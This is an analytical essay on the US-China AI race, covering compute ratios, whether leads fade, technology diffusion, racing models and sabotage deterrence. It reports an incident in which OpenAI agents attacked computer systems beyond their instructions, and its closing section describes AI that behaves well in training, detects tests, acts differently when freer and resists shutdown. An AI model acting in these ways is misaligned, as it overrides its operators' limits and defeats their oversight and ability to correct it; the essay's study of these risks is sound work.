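Other estimates of the American advantage in compute differ because they count different things. RAND put the American share of the world's compute at 77% in 2025 and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of eleven to one if the controls get stricter. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, compares only the top companies in each country and gets sixteen to one, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute calculates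 that a sixteenfold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, before allowing for distillation.

That gives a rough check on the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds a little over three months. An elevenfold advantage would then give a lead of about 11 months, close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, while a 24-month lead would require roughly a 170-fold advantage. A 24-month lead is therefore plausible only if the lead compounds, with better models speeding up American research by more than the extra chips would alone.

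Parrack explains that compute could make a lead last by letting a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers to design them. Research speed grows more slowly than compute, because some steps have to wait for others. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. That estimate is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed. An American company that cut its research compute to twice its rival's would still work about 1.4 times as fast, and could use the rest for safety and security.

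Compute also limits how many AI workers a country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5. The United States could then run 17 times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to assign several defenders to every Chinese AI that attacks a computer network. The extra workers would be useful even if Chinese models were just as good.

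Some evidence suggests that compute already works as research labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, twice the rate in March. The median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users nearly ten times as much. But Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments with groups of agents that adding more agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to help solve harder problems. If progress depends on a few hard ideas, nine times as many AI researchers could all get stuck on the same problems.

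Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail, and the figures above give an idea of how serious each one is.

- China might pool its compute while competing American companies could not. This would matter a great deal. Four Chinese companies of equal size, working as one, would have slightly more compute than an American company 3.5 times as big as each of them. China could make this gain only once, however, and the United States could answer it by pooling too, if its companies and its competition law allowed it.
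- Export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly. At the low estimate of 1.7 times the compute, the square-root rule gives research only 1.3 times as fast, which leaves little to spare for caution. Parrack's case for slowing down is therefore also a case for keeping the controls.
- The United States might misjudge its pace and fall behind. A company working 1.9 times as fast would make up a six-month deficit in about seven months. But that speed assumes equally good models, and the company behind would be using worse AI researchers than its rival, so it would take longer and might not catch up at all.

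### Using a lead to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies deliberately improve their models more slowly. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been told to attack, including Hugging Face's. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how such failures happen. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies and, if possible, an agreement with governments such as China's.

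Amodei had once told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. The new essay responds that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead without falling behind, so they should first get as far ahead as they can. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024, and Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead to allow more time for managing risks.

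Amodei's version is more cautious than Parrack's. If the lead is only a number of months, a country that is seven months ahead and waits seven months has no lead left to use in the next emergency. If the lead is in compute, the country still has its chips after the pause and can regain its lead. So the United States could slow down for longer if Parrack is right, although both plans would fail if its best models were stolen.

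Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that anyone would ever agree to use the lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. Qian also thinks they overrate China's other strengths. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn the extra power into AI. People this afraid of losing will probably find a new reason for alarm however large the lead is, and keep postponing the slowdown.

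The final step, an agreement with China, raises a further difficulty. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States is well ahead, and Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* takes the same view. US export controls are supposed to help get China to negotiate, but Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, quoted by NDTV, says China wants them removed if it is to cooperate on AI.

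### Why a few companies might stay in front

Much of the argument also applies to companies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a company with 500 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while one with 50 million has to recover $200. The bigger company can charge less, or earn more and train a better model next time. The expense keeps most newcomers out. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, up from about $410 billion the year before. Rents for older chips have also been rising, which favours companies that own their chips.

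Customers can add to the advantage because their questions and corrections show a company where its model fails, much as searches do for Google. Switching models or agents can also be difficult. A business that has built its software around one model must retest that software before changing to another, and a personal agent that holds information about its owner's accounts and habits is harder to replace than a chatbot.

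Large fixed costs explain why there might be only a few leading companies, but not why there would be only one. An older CNAS report predicted that rising training costs would produce an oligopoly at the frontier. It also found that the cost of training a model to any given level was falling about a thousandfold every five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in five years. Many companies can therefore afford to reach a level of capability that very few could afford to reach first.

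Prices show the same pressure. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI offered a model that it described as close to its best for $2 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $10 per million output tokens. Google charged the same for its new Gemini. The blogger thezvi, who reported both prices in *AI #188*, preferred a third company's model for most work but still used others for particular jobs, which people rarely do with search engines.

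Some businesses have automated the choice by sending requests through routing services, which can pass each one to the cheapest model that is good enough. Notes from the Circus' *The Race to Nowhere*, an opinion piece from the summer of 2026, says American companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February, with a peak of 46%, compared with an average of 11% before that. Those figures probably come from services that attract bargain hunters, and Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than the leading closed ones. Token counts also overstate how much Chinese models earn. If they handled 40% of the tokens at a fifth of the price, they would bring in only about 13% as much money as the American models did.

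American companies still get most of the income from AI, and several of them are rich enough to keep one another's prices down. Better models lead to more compute only if they bring in profits, or investors who expect profits, and profits are largest while a model has no equal. A company whose rivals match its best model within six months has about six months to earn back most of what it spent on training.

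## The view that there is no finish line and leads fade

Many political scientists and legal scholars expect rivals to keep catching up like this. Like Astral Codex Ten, they compare AI to technologies such as electricity. They make three independent arguments. The first is that AI has no threshold that a country could cross to win. The second is that the competition consists of several contests, and different countries can lead different ones. The third is that a new technology mostly enriches the countries that use it widely, which may not include the one that invented it.

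### No day on which one side has AGI

The arrival of AGI is unlikely to be as clear as that of the atomic bomb, which was first tested in New Mexico in July 1945. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, point out in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. They also describe AI as a broad category of technologies whose progress is more like a changing wave than a straight line.

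Suppose AGI means matching people at 100 kinds of mental work. The leader has reached 97 and the follower 93, and each adds one a month. In three months the leader will have AGI and the follower will be at 96, so the gap between them will still be four, just as it was before the leader reached AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that AGI is not a clear threshold, and that knowing someone had reached it would not tell anybody what to do (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Governments might not notice when it is reached. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the stages of the contest could be hard to tell apart if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable".

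Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that predictions about AGI contradict one another. For example, a book by Henry Kissinger and two technology executives predicts that AI will make it impossible for leaders to trust their intelligence reports, but will also let machines kill with great precision. Lindsay says that anything follows from a contradiction, so a story about AGI can have whatever ending its author likes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a government could have excellent weapons and still not know what its enemy is planning, and predictions of order and chaos may describe two possible futures.

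Both essays date from late 2025, and progress since then has weakened several of their doubts about AI. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still suffered from shallow reasoning, as they had in 2022, and that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. In 2026 AI solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents began to finish a large share of its shorter research tasks unaided. Shallow reasoning is no longer a fair description of the best models, although they still sometimes make things up. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", because computers don't care about anything. AI has made this progress without caring about anything, so that much confidence about 2041 is now very hard to defend.

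The argument about thresholds still holds, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. AI could improve very fast without there ever being a day on which one side wins. Lindsay's argument about military judgement also holds in part. Sensors can observe a battlefield and automated weapons can act on it, but somebody still has to decide what a war is for. A government could let a machine make that decision, but it wouldn't have to do so just because it had a better model.

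But gradual progress in ability can have sudden effects. If people still do 5% of AI research at their old pace, the whole process can't go more than 20 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If they do only 1%, the limit is 100 times. A country whose AI is slightly more capable than a rival's could therefore do research several times faster. Kokotajlo's steamships and aircraft also developed gradually, yet they could have beaten anything from a few decades earlier. So the lack of a threshold is a good reason to doubt that there is a finish line, but a much weaker reason to expect small leads to stay harmless.

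### Several contests at once

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, divides the competition into four parts: building the best models, controlling the most compute, getting the rest of the world to use a country's technology and standards, and putting AI into physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one doesn't automatically bring an edge in another, so Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, with two AI powers that are strong in different things. The United States would keep its lead in advanced AI services, helped by its much larger share of the world's compute. China would spread cheaper and slightly less advanced models abroad and would do better at putting AI into machines.

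There is good evidence that China is strong in those two areas. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and other developers have built over 180,000 models from them, according to an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Some users are American. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. China operates roughly two million industrial robots, by CFR's count, and accounted for 54% of new installations worldwide in 2024. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and can use the same battery and sensor suppliers as China's phone and electric car makers.

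China does not lead in every area of physical AI, though. Chan names the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving technology, and says American developers also make some of the best models for controlling robots. But these developers may find it harder than their Chinese rivals to mass-produce the robots.

Kahl thought a split result had become more likely in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then avoided buying them, and Washington has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Both changes weaken one of Kahl's reasons but not the whole forecast, since China didn't need the H200 to become good at making robots.

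A split can last only if the parts stay separate, and at present they seem to. In ChinaTalk, Qian examines the strengths that are supposed to help China catch up at the frontier and finds that they help very little. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, although Americans often worry that such researchers are going home. China also gets little advantage from data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

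The leads in models and robots might not stay separate if AI gets much better. If the best models could design robots and run the factories that make them, the leader in models could become the leader in robots too. The leader in robots could also become the leader in models if AI has to learn from the physical world before it can match people, because the country with the most robots would be best placed to train it. Kahl's forecast is sound for AI as it is today, but nobody knows whether it would hold for AI that can do nearly all mental work.

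The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, go further and reject the idea of a race. They say the space race had an end because somebody could plant a flag on the Moon, but a country could win for good in AI only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. They call the first use of a superweapon against a peaceful competitor a moral abomination, and want any politician considering this to say so openly.

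They also argue that a leader who speeds up often helps the followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. OpenAI had itself overtaken Google by using the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017.

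Some technologies hardly spread to competitors. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because followers need expensive factories and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. These exceptions matter for AI because the American lead in compute depends partly on China's inability to buy or make those lithography machines. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 shifted the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. But o1's kind of reasoning takes extra computation for every answer, so chips still matter. Their argument that leads fade is therefore much stronger for a lead in ideas than for a lead in hardware.

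Arbel and Tokson also argue that once a follower's AI starts improving itself, the follower will soon catch up unless self-improvement brings exponential gains. But the absence of exponential gains isn't enough to close the gap. If the leader gains 10 points a month and the follower later gains 10 points a month as well, the gap stays the same. For the follower to catch up, either the gains have to shrink as AI gets better or the follower has to copy some of the leader's. Arbel and Tokson do expect the gains to shrink, with electricity and industrial capacity as the eventual limits. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on that expectation.

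### Inventing a technology and using it

The best historical support for this view comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding argues that a country's power depends less on inventing the most important technologies than on spreading them through its economy. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use and which keep improving for decades. A competing, older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before others can enter.

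Ding tests the two accounts on the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Britain began the period as the most productive of the great powers. On the older account Germany should have overtaken it, because German companies dominated the most exciting new industry, synthetic dyes, and were among the leaders in electrical equipment. (An English chemist, William Perkin, had discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, so being first had not helped Britain much either.)

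Germany gained on Britain but didn't pass it. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that German output per person rose from 58% of the British level in 1870 to 74% in 1913, and American output per person rose from 77% to 108%. The United States overtook Britain while still buying many of its dyes from Germany.

Ding's explanation is that the Americans were best at spreading the use of machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal into precise shapes. Britain had done much of the early inventing, but American gunmakers used specialised machine tools to make interchangeable parts. In the 1850s the British government sent experts to study the method and bought American machines for its own rifle factory. American mechanics then took the same techniques into sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and each new industry made improvements that the others could use.

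On this account, the United States' advantage was its large number of competent mechanical engineers, although Germany had better university science and Britain had plenty of skilled craftsmen who had trained on the job. America's new technical colleges gave engineers similar training, so they could move between industries, and common standards for things like screw threads let one company's machines work with another's parts. The American economy clearly became the more productive one only about half a century after the British visit.

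This history shows that a country can lead the world in a glamorous new industry without becoming the most productive economy. It also shows that overtaking everyone else does not bring domination, since the United States did not gain control over Britain by becoming richer. But the case doesn't prove that diffusion was decisive, because the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron. Output per person is an imperfect measure of power, too. In 1914 Germany was poorer per person than Britain but strong enough to fight Britain, France and Russia at once.

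Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* explains why AI may spread slowly too. It distinguishes between new methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Methods can advance quickly while use lags far behind. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people want to see that a system is reliable before they depend on it. Companies also have to reorganise work, and laws and professional rules have to change. Some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world, and a drug trial takes months or years no matter how capable its designer is.

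Factories took decades to switch to electricity for reasons like these. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach about half until around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

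If AI spreads at anything like that pace, a lead of a few months in models will have little effect on the economy. Suppose one country gets a new kind of AI first and takes ten years to spread it through its economy, while another gets it six months later and takes eight years. The second finishes a year and a half earlier. The same could happen in the military. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, so a rival that approved models faster could put a slightly worse one into service sooner.

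Horowitz and Kahn therefore want the government to put more effort into adoption. They cite surveys in which 88% of companies' trial AI projects never reached regular use. The surveys predate the best agents of 2026 and may be out of date, but they show that a company can have access to a good model and still get little out of it.

### What China is aiming for

People who hold this view often say that China is already competing to adopt AI widely rather than to reach AGI first. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries. The main programme is called AI Plus, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus science. According to abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, it aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

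These targets are less impressive than they sound because they count the spread of AI agents and smart devices. Buying a new phone with an AI assistant may help the government reach 70%, but a factory's redesign of its production line is much harder to capture in such a figure. Ding also found in his book that China has historically been worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. That may be changing, since Georgetown University's CSET thinks China is now ahead of the United States in spreading AI across society.

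However, CSET denies that China has given up on AGI to do this. It says the state supports both projects and is trying several routes to AGI, including models that imitate the brain and AI that learns through a robot's body. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces official interest to the government's 2017 plan for AI. The latest five-year plan mentions "exploring paths" to AGI, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). That is a much weaker commitment than an order to build it by a certain date.

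Chinese companies have been more direct. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an expert Thompson interviewed, believes Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most outsiders think. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion, though it did not call for slowing down.

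CNAS considers four interpretations of all this and concludes that the truth is probably a mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come from contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect it to come from software that rapidly improves itself. Each country seems to favour the route that suits what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in America.

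The claim that China isn't racing to AGI was an exaggeration when people first made it, and it has become less true since. Even if it were true, it would be a poor argument against winner-take-all. If the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, a China focused on applications such as phone chatbots would be easier to beat. China's aims matter for deciding whether the United States needs to hurry, but we can't infer from them whether an American lead would last.

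### Why history might mislead

The best reply to Ding and to Narayanan and Kapoor is that no earlier general-purpose technology could do research or replace most labour. Engineers had to work out how to rearrange factories around electric motors, and somebody had to train those engineers. AGI could do much of that work itself. Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* describes it as the equivalent of millions of brilliant minds that work at machine speed without tiring. If a shortage of engineers is what slows a technology's spread, AGI should spread faster than any earlier technology because it could do the engineering itself.

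AI could also affect growth differently from earlier machines. Machines such as electric motors made workers more productive but still needed workers, so a country that kept adding machines without adding people gained less and less from each one. If AI can replace workers, a country can expand its workforce by building more data centres and robots, then use the extra output to build even more. A country with a large lead in compute would then also have a large lead in labour.

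The slow spread of earlier technologies is also weak evidence about AI research itself. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model the day it finishes training, without approval from a regulator or a customer. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt a quick economic victory, but it gives little reason to doubt the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo describe, which begins inside the company.

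Better AI might help the follower just as much as the leader, so this reply doesn't establish that the winner takes all. In Ding's history, a country that lacked engineers had to spend decades training them, but in future it might be able to download AI that does their work. If Chinese companies keep giving away good models, countries that have never built a frontier model could adopt AI faster than the United States does. Some delays also have nothing to do with a shortage of skill. Patients may not want a machine to treat them, and a government may protect jobs even when AI could do them better.

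The speed of adoption outside software would be a good test of whether history is misleading. AI is easiest to adopt in software, since a programmer can check new code in minutes and usually needs nobody's permission to use it. Adoption is much harder in medicine, construction and government. If AI were doing half the work in fields like these within five years of becoming good enough, the forty years that electric motors took would no longer be a useful guide. If it still did very little of that work after ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right, even if AI had solved every open problem in mathematics by then.

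Comparing countries would test Ding's theory more directly. If he is right, countries with many ordinary engineers should get more from AI than countries with few, and it should matter little which of them built the best model. If countries with few engineers did just as well, AI would have removed the scarcity that the theory depends on. If the country with the best models pulled ahead of others that got similar models a few months later and adopted them just as widely, being first would be worth far more than it was in the age of dyes and machine tools.

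## The view that seeking a decisive lead is fragile and defeats itself

Some philosophers and policy researchers argue against racing to build AGI even if the first one would give its owner a decisive advantage, a premise that usually leads people to conclude that their own country should hurry. If the winner will dominate everyone else, every contestant has a reason to skip precautions, and those who fall behind have a reason to sabotage or attack the leader. A bid for a decisive lead can therefore fail in several ways, and each becomes more likely as the prize looks bigger.

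### How a close race makes people cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe the first of these failures with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

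A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. If another team wins and its AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and measures how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if its e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead in capability by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

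- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − d, which is also its expected payoff.

Overtaking is the better option whenever s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. So the leader can stay in front only if its safety is no higher than d/e. (If d/e is 1 or more, the leader can afford complete safety.)

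A lead of 0.2 means that the leader's head start is a fifth of what a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions. With that lead, if e is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, it can maintain 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The technology and the winner are the same in both cases, but the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the follower's from 0 to 0.3, only because the teams mind losing less.

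Winner-take-all beliefs raise e. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies an e of about 1. For some people, e might be higher. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to think like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red", meaning that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. That would put e above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

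The formula also partly supports the case for racing. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, which is why Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want a long lead. But each team's capability is fixed in the model, so it doesn't cover what happens when both teams try to get further ahead at the same time.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race gets more dangerous when the teams know more. For two teams whose capabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% if both know everything. With e at 0.5, those figures fall to zero and 42%. A team that knows its rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh a definite increase in danger against a small chance that the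 cut will matter.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With five teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 83% if every team's capability is known to all. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

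Nobody knows how to measure d or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a company down, but some precautions make a product better, because customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions. It also assumes that the race has a finish line. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that the race to AGI has none, a company that cuts corners might gain a few weeks of sales, which is much less tempting than control of the world.

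There is some evidence that competition crowds out safety work. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team for keeping superintelligent AI under control, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. That fits the model, but a company can break such a promise for other reasons, and we can't tell from it how much the danger increased.

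### Why fear of disaster may not stop the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger wouldn't make everybody stop racing, however big it was, because the follower suffers from the leader's disaster just as much as the leader does.

In Tan's model, V is the value of the prize, D is the cost of a disaster to each side, π is the probability that the AI is safe, I is the cost of launching it, and S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

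leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, launching lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and the follower gets none of the prize. If a disaster lowers each country's payoff by 100, the leader can expect −46 and the follower −50. If it lowers each payoff by 1,000, they can expect −496 and −500. In both cases, the leader does better by 4.

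Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries launch even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A worse disaster enlarges this region because countries should expect to lose from more launches, yet no launch becomes less tempting. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more terrible war gives it more reason to hold back.

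The argument depends on a comparison that omits the option of neither country launching. Both would then get 0, which is much better than −46. Tan leaves this option out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will launch. An earlier RAND model covered the stage before that, when countries can still choose whether to race. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. On these models, fear of unsafe AGI can therefore prevent a race, but it may not stop one once each side is convinced that the other will launch.

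Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose each side believes that its own AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, this belief adds 10 units to the value of going first, and if it would do 1,000, the belief adds 100. So the people most worried about disaster may be the keenest to win. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as developers who have justified racing by saying they would be more responsible than their rivals, which can't be true of all of them.

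Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for the harm they cause and to share the prize. In the example above, a country that expects its rival to launch will rush to go first once the prize is worth 2. If the follower were sure of getting 40% of the prize, the prize would have to be worth 10 before the country rushed. With an equal split, no prize would be big enough to make it rush. So if AI is not winner-take-all, the race should be safer, as long as the contestants know this.

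### The trap for a country that expects to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race are reasons not to race. They grant that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

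They describe three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. But a project of this size needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers, which other countries can observe.
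- China might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the technology, it can keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a state with a motive for war would start one. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research, especially when many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted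 to military conflict, though the players didn't have to live with the consequences.

A race could also cause an unplanned war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe that they were ahead. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its weapons. A government that was losing ground might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear missiles, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also become more dangerous.

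*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, examines whether the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI is the greater danger. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could instead make relations between countries more stable. If governments are most likely to misjudge one another while nobody knows who is ahead, it might be safer to get through that period quickly. But this would help only if both sides were secure at the end of it, and a decisive advantage would leave one at the other's mercy.

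### Could sabotage keep the peace?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could make the world safer. In a 2025 strategy paper, they argued that any country making an open bid for superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from making such a bid. The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

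If this view is right, a lead becomes more fragile as it gets closer to being decisive, because rivals then have the most reason to destroy it. Threatening to destroy it may also take fewer resources than racing, since a country might be able to stop a project it could never match.

But the threat works only if rivals can see what a project is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any particular building. In time, developers may be able to build dangerous systems in smaller data centres or across many sites. Bombing the largest data centres would slow developers down but probably wouldn't stop them for good.

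Sabotage could also become harder. A leading project could use thousands of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in its software, and would have good reason to guard its buildings and screen its staff. Even countries with skilled hackers have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage by cyberattack, including during wars. AI might make such attacks more effective, though nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. If better defences ruled out the milder options, a government that felt threatened would be left with missiles. It might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a major breakthrough was happening inside.

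Deterrence also requires every government to know which projects will provoke an attack. This is fairly easy with nuclear weapons, because a launch is unmistakable and everyone knows what follows. But with AI, no one can say when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time for safety research and negotiation, but they are unsure whether it would make war less likely overall.

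Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence altogether. It relies on the same suicide region as Tan, where everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so each side treats the risk as "a terrifying 'cost of doing business'". This is a good objection to the hope that fear of rogue AI will deter anyone, but a weaker one to the threat of sabotage, because the leader would lose its project while the follower kept its own. In Tan's equations, that loss would fall on the leader alone and wouldn't cancel out. Whether MAIM could work depends more on whether countries can carry out the threat without starting a war.

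### How the winner could still lose

A country could avoid war, finish first, and then lose control of what it had built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre considers this and three other ways the race could end. The contestants might destroy one another's ability to continue, several might reach superintelligence at about the same time, or one might win outright, which would require stopping all the others as well as finishing first. If the AI ends up in control instead, no country or company wins.

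Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for doing what people want. Rendall and colleagues explain that this shapes how a system behaves without revealing why, since many different goals could earn the same rewards. A system might behave well in training and then act differently once it has more freedom. Testing may not reveal this, because the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence might try to prevent people from switching it off even if it wasn't hostile to them.

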